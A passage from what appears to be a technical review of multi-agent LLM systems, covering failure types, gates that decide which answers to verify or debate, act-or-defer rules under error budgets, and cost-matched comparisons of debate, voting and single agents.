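- **Missing verification.** An agent passes on a result that nobody has checked. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline whose later agents gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found substantial evidence.
- **Incorrect verification.** An agent does check, but too superficially. Gemini 3 Flash often spotted the right signs of a computer fault and then declared success without confirming them.
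- **Premature termination.** An agent stops before it has finished the task.
- **Failure to recognise completion.** An agent does not know when the task is done, so it may keep working or repeat itself.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports that incorrect verification makes up 9.1% of all recorded failures, premature termination 6.2% and repeated steps 15.7%. Misalignment between agents, a category rather than a single type, accounts for 32.3%. These shares match the Berkeley researchers' own, so they are not a replication.

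In a newer study, Sebin and colleagues applied MAST to 310 logs of agents diagnosing faults in computer systems, using Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi-K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. Incorrect verification was the strongest predictor of failure across all three models. For Gemini, they report a 52% increase in incorrect verification in failed runs compared with successful ones.

This is only partial confirmation. Three of the people who worked on the IBM report, Mert Cemri, Melissa Pan and Ion Stoica, are from the Berkeley group, and the logs seem to come from single agents using tools, not teams. The association is also partly true by definition, because when an agent approves a wrong final result, the run has failed and the approval counts as incorrect verification. Sebin and colleagues list incorrect verification as fatal in one place and as recoverable in another.

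The stopping failures differed by model. Kimi-K2 often quit just before solving the problem or kept repeating the same steps. Repetition also appeared in more than 90% of its successful runs, where the agent often had reason to query the same measurement twice, so repetition alone did not indicate failure. Sebin and colleagues recommend that the model not decide when to stop. In their setting, a program would let the agent finish only after an alert had cleared or a measurement had returned to normal, and would interrupt the agent if it kept repeating the same action.

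MAST does not cover every system because its logs come from agents that share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds failures that arise when each agent has private information. For example, an agent may never discover that another has the ability it needs.

Finding a failure in a log is also easier than showing that a change has fixed it. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) found that how a system fails depends on the run's history as well as the task. If a builder adds a verifier and the next run succeeds, the agents may simply have taken a different path. The paper recommends keeping the history up to the change, altering only that step, and checking whether the original fault is gone.

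## Choosing which answers to check further and which to hand to a person

Debating every answer or testing it against sources takes a lot of computation, and any check that can change an answer will make some correct ones wrong. Many systems therefore use a gate, a test that decides whether a question gets a further check. The simplest gate collects a few independent answers, accepts the answer if they all match, and checks further only if they differ.

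Suppose the first answers take three calls per question, a further check takes ten, and the first answers match on 70% of questions. Checking every question takes 13 calls per question. A gate that checks only the questions where the first answers differ cuts the average to 3 + 0.3 × 10 = 6. With these call counts, the reduction depends only on how often the answers match. The gate lowers accuracy if the check would have corrected more of the matching answers than it made wrong.

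*From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) counts the labels that debate improved and worsened in a system that classifies how the parts of an argument relate. Debating every case improved 249 labels and worsened 236. A gate then limited debate to the 14% of cases on which the managing agent was least certain. Where that agent's confidence margin was below 0.6, debate improved 54 labels and worsened 41. Where the margin was above 0.8, debate changed 49 labels, 62% of them for the worse. Chance could explain either difference, but both are in the direction that would support debating only the uncertain cases.

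### When a close vote is the wrong one to check

A gate that checks only disputed answers relies on agreement being a sign of correctness, but agents that share a bad source may agree on a wrong answer. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculate how much this matters by computing exact probabilities for nine synthetic yes-or-no votes, without running any language models.

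The table compares ways of choosing which cases to send to a verifier, whose answer replaces the majority's and is wrong 2% of the time. In 90% of cases, each agent is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. In the other 10%, the agents share a bad source, and each is wrong 80% of the time or, in a more severe version, 90%. "Closest votes" means checking splits of 5–4 and 6–3, and the other methods check the same share of cases.

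| Agents' error rate with a bad source | Cases checked | Error with no checks | Random checks | Closest votes | Largest expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26.2% | 11.57% | 9.06% | 7.93% | 7.93% |
| 90% | 24.1% | 11.75% | 9.41% | 9.98% | 6.73% |

In the severe version, checking the closest votes is worse than checking at random. Krishnamaneni and Kurni's formulas also give the chance that the majority is wrong at each split, which explains the reversal:

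| Vote | Majority wrong, 80% version | Majority wrong, 90% version |
|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 26.0% | 20.8% |
| 6–3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| 7–2 | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| 8–1 | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| 9–0 | 10.0% | 24.3% |

In ordinary cases, each of the nine agents is right 80% of the time. If a bad source makes each agent wrong 80% of the time, unanimous votes are equally common in both kinds of case. The margin then gives no information about whether the source is bad, and close votes are the riskiest. If the bad source instead makes each agent wrong 90% of the time, the agents are unanimous in 39% of bad-source cases but only 13% of ordinary ones. A unanimous vote is then more suspicious than a 5–4 vote, so it is best to check unanimous votes first.

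The verifier also has to be unaffected by the bad source. If it is always wrong in the cases that source affects, checking every answer in the 80% version gives an error rate of 11.80%, slightly worse than checking none. The best cutoff tested under that condition was to check only the 5–4 votes, which gave an error rate of 10.39%.

The model leaves out a lot, including differences in agents' skill and in the cost of checks. A builder also won't know the error rates needed to rank cases by expected benefit. Krishnamaneni and Kurni suggest estimating them from cases with known answers, sampled at every margin. A gate that never checks unanimous answers provides no evidence of how often they are wrong, so it is worth checking a random sample of them too.

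### Agreement within one trusted model

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Before Diversity*, use a gate to decide when a group of models may overrule a trusted one:

1. The trusted model answers once at temperature 0 and twice more at temperature 0.7.
2. If all three answers match, the system returns the first one. This takes three calls.
3. If they differ, or if a program can't read one of them, four models from other families each answer the question.
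4. A final call reads the trusted model's first answer and the four new ones, and writes a combined answer. The total is now eight calls.

If the three answers match on a share q of questions, the average number of calls per question is 3q + 8(1 − q) = 8 − 5q. A system without the gate, which always combines the trusted model's answer with the other four, needs six calls per question. The gate saves calls only if the three answers match on more than 40% of questions.

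The effect on accuracy also has an exact formula:

gain over always combining = q(a − b)

Here a is the accuracy of the trusted model's first answer, and b is the accuracy of the combined answer, both measured only on questions where the three answers match. The formula needs no assumption about independence, because the two systems return the same answer to every other question. A similar formula compares the gated system with the trusted model alone:

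gain over the trusted model = (1 − q)(r − d)

Among the questions where the three answers differ, r is the share on which combining the answers corrects a wrong answer, and d is the share on which it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

Li and colleagues tested the system on 175 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench and 180 questions from GPQA Diamond, then repeated the GPQA test with a different trusted model. The numbers after each gain show how many questions only the gated system got right and how many only its rival got right.

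| Setting | Three answers match | Average calls | Gain over always combining | Gain over a vote of nine samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.7% | 7.9 | 0.0 points (0 and 0) | 6.9 points (24 and 12) |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.3% | 4.3 | 2.8 points (13 and 8) | 2.2 points (9 and 5) |
| GPQA Diamond, different trusted model | 39.4% | 6.0 | 6.7 points (12 and 0) | 12.8 points (26 and 3) |

On LiveCodeBench, the gate had almost no effect because the system compared programs as text, and programs that do the same job are rarely written identically. The system's accuracy of 59.4% therefore came from combining the models' answers. The vote of nine samples, which scored 52.6%, was a weak baseline because exact matching can't find a majority among programs that nearly all differ. Li and colleagues suggest comparing what the programs do when they run.

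On GPQA Diamond, the system scored 75.0% and the trusted model alone scored 68.9%. All of that difference came from the 48 questions on which the three answers differed, where combining them gave 11 more correct answers than the trusted model alone. On the other 132 questions, the system kept the trusted model's answer. This gave five more correct answers than always combining, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

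The gate succeeded most clearly in the third setting, where it prevented 12 errors and caused none. But that test reused the same questions and some of the same replies, and Li and colleagues present it as a sensitivity analysis, not a separate confirmation. The gate also misses errors that the model makes consistently, because all three of the answers it compares come from that one model.

### Starting a debate only when it is needed

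Several methods begin with one agent's answer and start a debate only if that answer looks doubtful, so an easy question can be answered with a single model call. They differ mainly in how they decide whether an answer is doubtful.

DOWN (Eo and colleagues, 2025) starts a debate when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. *iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2025) found that wrong answers often came with high confidence, sometimes higher than that of right answers. Its method asks the agent to answer, argue for a plausible alternative, and rate its confidence in both. A program extracts 41 features from the reply, such as hedging words, contrasts and readability scores. A small neural network uses these features to score whether the answer is safe to keep, and a debate starts if the score is below 0.7. Fan and colleagues trained the network on two datasets and tested it on six others, with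 Gemini 2.0 Flash as the agent.

| Test | One agent | Debate on every question | DOWN | iMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | 76.6%, 653 tokens | 81.9%, 4,034 tokens | 79.2%, 1,161 tokens | 82.0%, 1,300 tokens |
| MMLU | 86.8%, 764 tokens | 89.5%, 3,348 tokens | 88.3%, 901 tokens | 89.2%, 1,010 tokens |
| GSM8K | 71.3%, 618 tokens | 76.4%, 3,446 tokens | 72.6%, 812 tokens | 84.8%, 1,025 tokens |

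iMAD can beat a system that debates everything because it skips many debates that would have spoiled a right answer. On GSM8K, debating everything turned 14.0% of all answers from right to wrong, and iMAD avoided most of this damage by skipping debates on 11.3% of all questions.

iMAD also skips debates that would have helped. On MedQA, debate could correct 11.9% of all answers. iMAD started a debate for 7.1% and missed the other 4.8%, or two in five of the correctable errors. On MMLU, it missed half of the correctable errors. Fan and colleagues explain that wrong answers to short factual questions tend to sound fluent and confident, which gives the network little to detect.

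The large gain on GSM8K calls for some caution. Gemini 2.0 Flash's 71.3% is surprisingly low for school mathematics, and the limit of 512 tokens per reply may have cut some answers short. The comparison with DOWN is also less relevant to a builder who has a calibration set and could use it to tune DOWN's threshold. Fan and colleagues fixed the threshold at 0.8 because they wanted methods that need no labelled data from the test subject.

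*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) presents LASE, a system that decides whether to check an answer further using only the model's probabilities at the tokens that state the final answer. LASE brings in another agent if any of these tokens had too low a probability, or if the probabilities at that point were spread too widely over alternatives. The second agent looks for faults, and the original agent revises its answer. If the answer is still uncertain, a supporting agent contributes, and after that the system can call on an expert agent. The process stops as soon as the revised answer passes the probability test.

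On MATH-500 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, LASE scored 87.2% with about 1,100 tokens per question. A vote of seven scored 86.4% with 5,200 tokens, and a three-agent debate scored 74.8% with 11,800. With GPT-4.1-mini, all three methods scored between 73.8% and 74.2%, so LASE's only advantage there was that it used fewer tokens. Some of these scores look unreliable. GPT-4.1-mini alone scored 73.0% on MATH-500, which mixes easy and hard problems, but 79.8% on a set containing only the hardest level. Faulty answer extraction could explain this.

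Yoa and colleagues tested their signal, the probability of the least probable answer token, on 2,000 answers to MATH-500 problems. Accuracy was 50.9% when this probability was below 0.5 and 85.5% when it was at least 0.99. The signal is informative, but about one in seven of the most confident answers was wrong, and a gate based on this signal alone would accept them. Yoa and colleagues also prove that LASE is more accurate than its first agent alone. The proof assumes that reading an unhelpful reply does no harm on average, but the earlier debate experiments give good reason to doubt this.

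HCP-MAD, by Liu, Yao and colleagues, always gets an answer from each of two models and starts a debate when they disagree. With Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it scored 54.0% on GPQA and 85.2% on MATH-500, compared with 51.0% and 80.8% for DOWN using the same pair. On GSM8K the two methods were almost equal, at 95.8% and 95.7%.

| Method | Signal that starts further work | Saving compared with debating everything | Evidence of missed errors |
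|---|---|---|---|
| DOWN | One agent's confidence is low | 71% of tokens on MedQA | Accuracy 2.7 points below full debate on MedQA |
| iMAD | A trained network detects hesitation | 68% of tokens on MedQA | 40% of correctable errors missed on MedQA |
| LASE | A token in the answer was uncertain | 91% of tokens on MATH-500 | 14.5% of the most confident answers wrong |
| HCP-MAD | Two different models disagree | No debate when the first two answers match | Up to a quarter of matching answers wrong |

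The last column mixes different measures, so it can't be used to rank the methods. LASE needs token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide. HCP-MAD works with any model that returns an answer.

### Acting or deferring

Sometimes no affordable check settles a question. The system can then defer, which means withholding an automatic answer and passing the case to a person or a stronger system. In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for this decision in debates over multiple-choice questions. The owner of the system states a budget β, the largest acceptable share of all cases in which the system acts on a wrong answer. After each round of debate, the system takes these steps:

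1. It summarises the debate by two numbers, the average probability that the agents give to the top answer and that answer's lead over the runner-up.
2. It finds the k calibration cases whose numbers were most similar after the same round.
3. It calculates q̂, the share of those cases in which the top answer was right.
4. It subtracts an allowance for bias, because similar cases are not identical, and another for chance, because k cases may have been lucky.
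5. It acts if the result reaches a threshold. Otherwise it holds another round, or defers if this was the last one.

The result of the fourth step is a cautious estimate of the chance that the answer is right:

L = q̂ − b − √( ln(Tm/δ) / 2k )

Here b is the allowance for bias, T is the maximum number of rounds, and m is the number of different values of k that the system tries before taking the highest L. The remaining symbol, δ, comes from the way the rule divides the budget:

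β = δ + α + ε

The first part, δ, covers the chance that an estimate L is too high. The last part, ε, covers information lost by reducing a whole debate to two numbers. The remaining part, α, is the error rate the system tolerates when it acts, so the threshold for L is 1 − α.

Wang, Xie and colleagues set δ to 3% and ε to 2%. With a budget of 15%, α is 10% and the system acts when L is at least 0.90. They used up to four rounds and tried 128, 256 and 512 similar cases, for which the allowance for chance is 0.153, 0.108 and 0.076 respectively. If the top answer was right in 99% of the 512 most similar cases, L is 0.99 − b − 0.076, and the system acts only if b, the allowance for bias, is at most about 0.014.

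The guarantee holds provided the calibration cases resemble the new ones, b is large enough and ε covers the lost information. The researchers estimate b from a separate part of the calibration data by measuring how much accuracy varies between debates with similar numbers. They assume the value of ε and test it for obvious failures, but they can't prove it.

Anyone reproducing the method will also find a gap in its description. According to the appendix, an answer's probability is the share of the three agents that gave it. This definition would allow only three different summaries of a debate, for votes of 3–0, 2–1 and 1–1–1, but the reported distances between debates require many more.

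### Results and the size of the budget

Three agents (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B) debated questions from six benchmarks. The table shows "wrong actions" as a share of all questions, including deferred ones.

| Test | Budget | Error if the system always answers after the last round | Questions answered | Accuracy on those | Wrong actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 33% | 8% | 84.4% | 96.4% | 3.0% |
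| ARC (school science) | 22% | 5% | 75.5% | 97.1% | 2.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 38% | 16% | 71.1% | 93.9% | 4.4% |
| GPQA | 77% | 28% | 53.3% | 82.5% | 9.4% |
| LogiQA (logic puzzles) | 31% | 24% | 27.9% | 88.9% | 3.2% |
| MuSR | 76% | 34% | 9.0% | 70.3% | 2.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, a baseline called selective prediction answered 97.4% of questions at 85.0% accuracy. It uses one threshold on the top answer's probability, set so that wrong actions on the training data stay within the budget. The new method was much more accurate but answered far fewer questions. A plain confidence threshold tuned to answer about the same share as the new method reached 93.8% accuracy, against 93.9% for the new method. A trained classifier reached 94.2%. The new method therefore doesn't pick out more reliable answers than a tuned threshold, but it does offer a way to set the operating point in advance, from a stated budget.

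The main experiment is a poor test of that benefit because every error budget in the table is larger than the error rate of a system that always answers after the last round and never defers. On MMLU-Pro, such a system would be wrong on about 16% of questions, so a guarantee of at most 38% errors is not useful.

The low rates of wrong action came partly from how the researchers chose the budgets. For each benchmark, they tried budgets set at multiples of the final error rate on training data. They kept the multiple that let the system answer the most questions while using no more than a tenth of the budget. On MMLU-Pro, this search, which is much like tuning a threshold, amounted to aiming for less than 4% wrong actions.

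The more demanding test is in the appendix and uses the same fixed budget for every benchmark. Each table cell gives the share of questions answered and the accuracy on those questions.

| Test | Budget 15% | Budget 20% | Budget 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 74.9% at 98.5% | 80.3% at 97.5% | 84.0% at 96.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 29.8% at 98.0% | 48.8% at 96.8% | 64.1% at 95.2% |
| ARC | None answered | 74.4% at 96.9% | 97.3% at 96.1% |
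| LogiQA | None answered | None answered | 22.2% at 89.5% |
| GPQA and MuSR | None answered | None answered | None answered |

Wrong actions stayed within the budget in every case, usually by a wide margin. On MMLU-Pro with a budget of 15%, the system acted wrongly on 0.6% of all questions. But on ARC with the same budget, it deferred every question, although answering all of them would have produced errors on only about 5%. With a budget of 10%, it deferred every question on all four benchmarks for which the paper reports that setting.

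With a 15% error budget on MMLU-Pro, selective prediction answered 97.3% of questions, with 14.5% wrong actions. This is the better result if the owner accepts errors on 15% of cases, because it leaves far less work for people. The new method suits an owner who wants very few errors, but its stated budget is not a good guide to the error rate the owner will get.

The formal guarantee is also weaker for the people who receive the answers, because the budget counts deferred cases, which never reach them. The guaranteed upper limit on the error rate among answered cases is α + ε + δ/p, where p is the share of cases answered. On MMLU-Pro with a 15% budget, that limit is 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.03/0.298, or 22%, though the measured rate was 2%.

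The paper also reports results for simple consensus and confidence rules, but the figures are inconsistent. On MMLU-Pro, for example, it says a confidence rule answered 69.8% of questions at 84.5% accuracy and acted wrongly on 15.5% of all questions, though the first two numbers imply that it acted wrongly on only 10.8%.

### Calibration data and subjects of unequal difficulty

The method needs a lot of calibration data. On MMLU-Pro with a 15% budget, cutting the number of searchable calibration cases from 5,319 to 1,329 reduced the share of questions answered from 26.8% to 0.1%. Each calibration case requires a full debate of three agents over four rounds, so 5,319 cases take about 64,000 model calls.

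Setting an error budget in proportion to a subject's error rate can also send the wrong cases to people. When Wang, Xie and colleagues applied their MMLU-Pro multiple to each subject's error rate, the budget was 14% for mathematics and 80% for law. The system then deferred every mathematics question, although answering them all would have produced errors only about 6% of the time. It answered 74.3% of the law questions, and more than a quarter of those answers were wrong. On one BIG-Bench task the budget was 119%, which permits every answer to be wrong. An owner should set the budget by how much harm an error does, which has little to do with how hard the subject is.

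### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control, another baseline in the same experiments, offers a guarantee with far less data. It sets one threshold for all cases. Starting with a threshold so strict that the system never acts, the builder loosens it for as long as

(wrong actions + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ β

where n is the number of calibration cases. With 999 cases and a budget of 5%, the threshold may allow up to 49 wrong actions. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next case is a wrong action. If new cases resemble the calibration cases, the expected share of wrong actions stays within the budget, whatever the score measures. A poor score only means that the system has to defer more.

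On MMLU-Pro, when allowed up to 15% wrong actions, this method answered 97.6% of questions, with 14.8% wrong actions. With the main experiment's limit of 38%, it answered every question after the first round and was wrong 20.1% of the time.

The guarantee applies only to the average over all cases. A system could keep its overall rate of wrong actions within a 5% limit while having a rate of 1% in most subjects and 20% in one. A builder who needs a limit for a particular subject must calibrate separately on enough cases from that subject.

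### Routing a thousand cases

The following example combines a gate, a verifier and deferral. Its rates are invented, but a builder would measure the real ones on a calibration set. Three agents answer each of 1,000 cases, and the system records their sources.

- In 600 cases the answers match and rest on separate sources. The shared answer is wrong in 15 of them.
- In 100 cases the answers match but rest on a single source. The shared answer is wrong in 20.
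- In 300 cases the answers differ. The most common answer is wrong in 120.

The system immediately accepts the 600 answers with separate sources and sends the other 400 to a verifier. The verifier accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The system passes every rejected case to a person, who gets 95% of them right.

| Route | Cases | Agents' answer right | Agents' answer wrong | Errors left |
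|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted at once | 600 | 585 | 15 | 15 |
| Checked further, then accepted | 236 | 208 | 28 | 28 |
| Checked further, then deferred | 164 | 52 | 112 | 8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 845 | 155 | 51 |

Returning the most common answer every time would leave 155 errors. The routed system leaves 43 in its automatic answers and about 8 in the person's. Nearly a third of the cases sent to the person already had a right answer, and reviewing them is part of the work of catching the wrong ones.

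A gate based only on agreement would also have accepted the 100 answers that rest on a single source. Automatic errors would have risen from 43 to 59, and the person would have received 132 cases instead of 164. Checking those answers removes 16 automatic errors and sends the person 32 more cases, half of which the agents had answered correctly.

Whether this system meets a 5% limit on wrong actions depends on which cases the owner counts. Wrong actions make up 4.3% of all 1,000 cases but 5.1% of the 836 that receive an automatic answer. If the person has time to review only 100 of the 164 deferred cases, the system should leave the other 64 unanswered, because releasing the agents' answers to them would add about 44 errors, roughly doubling the number of wrong automatic answers.

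## Measuring whether the checks are worth their cost

The routed system in the last example leaves 51 errors instead of 155. Whether that reduction is worthwhile depends on what the checks cost and what the same money would have achieved if spent elsewhere.

### Calls, tokens and waiting time

Counting calls leaves out how much the agents read. Suppose five agents debate a question, each reply takes 500 tokens, and every prompt contains all five latest answers, including the agent's own. Each agent then reads 2,500 tokens of answers per round, and the group reads 5 × 2,500 = 12,500. Ten agents would read 10 × 10 × 500 = 50,000. Doubling the group doubles both the number of readers and the amount each one reads, so the total number of answer tokens read per round grows with the square of the number of agents.

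With n agents, a question of q tokens and replies of a tokens, a plain vote uses n(q + a) tokens. Each round of debate then adds

n(q + a) + n²a

The table applies this to the example. The last column counts the calls that have to happen one after another.

| Design | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written | Calls in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1 | 300 | 500 | 1 |
| Vote of five | 5 | 1,500 | 2,500 | 1 |
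| Vote of five, then a verifier reads the winning answer | 6 | 2,300 | 3,000 | 2 |
| Five answers, then a central agent combines them | 6 | 4,300 | 3,000 | 2 |
| Five agents, each revising alone once | 10 | 5,500 | 5,000 | 2 |
| One round of debate in a ring | 10 | 10,500 | 5,000 | 2 |
| One round of debate, everyone reads everyone | 10 | 15,500 | 5,000 | 2 |
| Two rounds of debate, everyone reads everyone | 15 | 29,500 | 7,500 | 3 |

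One round of full debate uses about as many tokens as 26 independent votes. If an input token costs a fifth as much as an output token, the debate costs about as much as 14 votes. Ten votes use the same number of model calls as the debate, but they are too weak a baseline by either measure.

Waiting time depends on the slowest reply in each round. If a reply usually takes 10 seconds but one in ten takes 30, a single agent takes 12 seconds on average. A round with five agents takes about 18, because there is a 41% chance that at least one of them is slow.

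Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, used small models to compare three agents debating for three rounds with a vote over nine independent samples. The debate was no more accurate than the vote and took 1.6 times as long. Both generated almost the same number of tokens, but the debate used 3.4 times as many in total.

A drop in tokens used per agent can hide a rise in the total. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) studied agents that build web applications and found that tokens used per agent were lowest with about eight agents, while total use kept rising as the team grew beyond that.

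### A fair comparison

A builder can compare designs in seven steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers from the system's own subject, and give every design the same ones.
2. Log every call, including retries and calls to judges, with its tokens, price and duration.
3. Run three baselines: one agent answering once, one agent told to think longer, and a plain vote that spends at least as much as the design being tested.
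4. Change one part at a time. Compare stopping rules under the same method of aggregation, then compare methods of aggregation on the same recorded answers.
5. Mark each question on which the design corrected the baseline's answer and each on which it spoiled a right one.
6. Repeat the runs, and report a margin of error with every difference.
7. Choose the best design on half of the questions and test it on the other half.

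Two designs can use equal resources in several senses. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six quantities to log: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, waiting time, independent samples and calls to outside tools. Two designs can rarely match on all six, so the builder should decide which ones matter before seeing any results.

A debate and its baseline may not need to use exactly the same number of tokens. If a debate does no better than a vote that used fewer tokens, the debate has failed the test, because the vote had no token advantage. But if the debate does better than that vote, its extra tokens may explain the lead, so a builder who wants to claim a gain from debate needs a baseline that used at least as many tokens. The useful baseline that takes the fewest tokens is a vote on the agents' first answers, which every debate already contains.

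Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies and found that many of the results depended on the choice of baseline. In 123 comparisons, a multi-agent system beat a single answer from one agent, but in 53 of those it did not beat a vote over several samples. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits of multi-agent systems, so these figures don't show how common the problem is in the wider literature.

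The last two steps guard against luck. In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) used 200 paired runs to compare set-ups that they treated as equivalent. One set-up won 34, lost 24 and tied 142, an apparent gain of 5 points with a margin of error of about 7. An earlier batch had shown an 18-point gap, which a second batch did not reproduce. Trying many designs makes lucky results more likely. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated twenty designs, none better than the baseline. A naive test still certified a winner 24.6% of the time, while a nested test that accounted for the search across designs did so 2.0% of the time.

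### An example with 500 questions

Suppose three agents answer 500 questions and the system takes a vote on each. The agents then debate, revising their answers four times, and vote again, which takes 12 extra calls per question. The second vote is right on 18 questions that the first vote got wrong, and wrong on 10 that the first vote got right. On the other 472 questions, both votes are right or both are wrong.

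The gain is 8 answers out of 500, or 1.6 percentage points. To see whether luck could explain it, the builder needs only the 28 questions on which exactly one of the votes was right. If debate made no difference on average, each of these would be equally likely to be a correction or a spoiled answer, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 10, in either direction, would be 18.5%. This is the p-value from the exact McNemar test. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −0.5 to +3.7 points.

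The two overall accuracies don't contain enough information for this test. If the debate had corrected nine answers and spoiled one, the gain would also have been 1.6 points, but the p-value would have been 0.02. At the rates in the example, the builder would need about 1,700 questions for an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05.

The debate made 500 × 12 = 6,000 extra calls and produced 8 more right answers, which is 750 calls for each additional right answer. If the true gain is 3.7 points, each additional right answer takes about 330 calls. If the true gain is zero, extra debate does not increase the number of right answers on average.

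At one cent per call, 750 calls cost $7.50. That is a small expense if a wrong answer means someone spends an hour undoing a payment, but a large one if the user can just ask again. The calculation also gives equal weight to correcting a wrong answer and spoiling a right one. If spoiling a right answer does twice as much harm as correcting a wrong one does good, ten spoiled answers outweigh 18 corrections, and the debate would not be worth running even if the calls were free.

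The builder should also consider other ways to get more right answers. The first vote used only three calls per question, so a larger vote might produce the same gain with fewer calls than debate. A gate that sends only some questions to debate might also help. Suppose the agents' first answers differ on 150 of the questions, and debate corrects 17 of these answers and spoils 8. Debating only those questions would gain 9 right answers and take 1,800 calls, or 200 calls per answer gained. Human review is another option. If a person charges $4 to review an answer and the system can flag a set in which half are wrong, each error found costs $8. That is about what debating every question costs per answer gained, and the person is less likely to share the models' mistakes.

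### One agent and several on the same budget

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of a single agent with teams given equal resources. It set the same limit on thinking tokens, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, for one agent and five kinds of team. The limit ranged from 100 to 10,000 tokens per question, and the agents in each team shared it. The study tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro on questions from FRAMES and MuSiQue, two tests that require combining several facts.

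In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps and each agent passed its result to the next. In the debate, two agents answered and criticised each other, and a judge chose an answer. The team with roles had two solvers, a fact extractor, and a sceptic. In the ensemble, a judge chose among independent answers instead of taking a majority vote. The fifth team, which solved separate subtasks in parallel, never had the highest average. The table gives average accuracy over the four models and both tests.

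| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential | Debate | Roles | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 36.3% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 36.5% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 38.1% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 39.8% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.7% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

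At token limits of 500 and above, a single agent had the highest average, though at 10,000 tokens it led the best team by only 0.3 points. The single agent also used much less of its limit. With Qwen on MuSiQue and a limit of 10,000, it used 1,462 thinking tokens and scored 27.1%, while the debate used 4,465 and scored 24.4%.

Tran and Kiela also published paired counts for 1,175 MuSiQue questions at a limit of 1,000. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent got 124 questions right that the sequential team got wrong, and the team got 72 right that the single agent got wrong. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (McNemar test, p < 0.001). The paper's confidence intervals are less reliable. One interval for the single Qwen agent runs from 26.8% to 27.6%, but with 1,175 questions it should extend about 2.5 points in each direction.

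The paper supports these results with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Agents in a team pass on messages derived from the question and their own reasoning. A message can leave out information about the right answer but can't add any that wasn't already in that material. An ideal reader of the full material therefore does at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages. Real models are not ideal readers, so a team might still do better when a single agent uses its material badly.

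To test this, Tran and Kiela damaged the reasoning that Qwen wrote before its answer. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, a single agent still scored higher than the sequential team, 24.3% to 21.7%. When they replaced 70%, the team scored higher, 22.5% to 20.0%. Adding irrelevant sentences did not put the team ahead.

Multi-agent systems also did better than single agents at the 100-token limit, but part of that lead came from exceeding the limit. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES, the sequential team scored 65.4% with 281 reported thinking tokens, while the single agent scored 36.8% with 84. The third exception was debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue. At a limit of 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0%, compared with 41.9% for one agent and 45.5% for one agent told to consider several interpretations first. The reported thinking-token count for debate was about twice that of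 the agent told to consider several interpretations.

Bertalanič and Fortuna compared their debates with a single agent, which they told to try several approaches and check its work. They allowed it ten times the usual reply length, but it always stopped well before that limit. Each table cell gives accuracy and tokens per question.

| Test and model | One agent | One careful agent | Debate among ten |
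|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6%, 207 | 43.5%, 630 | 58.8%, 18,240 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7%, 760 | 18.7%, 1,543 | 20.7%, 23,816 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7%, 252 | 40.0%, 1,109 | 39.3%, 17,809 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3%, 253 | 66.7%, 619 | 60.7%, 17,401 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7%, 786 | 70.0%, 1,536 | 62.0%, 28,631 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0%, 290 | 46.7%, 1,408 | 45.0%, 18,723 |

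The careful agent beat the debate in four of six cases and never used more than 8% as many tokens. The large exception is Qwen on GSM-Hard, where the debate scored 15 points higher than the careful agent but still lower than revising alone.

Voting also did better in two other comparisons at equal token use. *Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) compared voting with debate under 980 combinations of settings. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of them, and debate was significantly better in only 0.5%. The gap was largest with small token budgets, where reading the other replies used most of the tokens available for reasoning, and it nearly disappeared with large ones.

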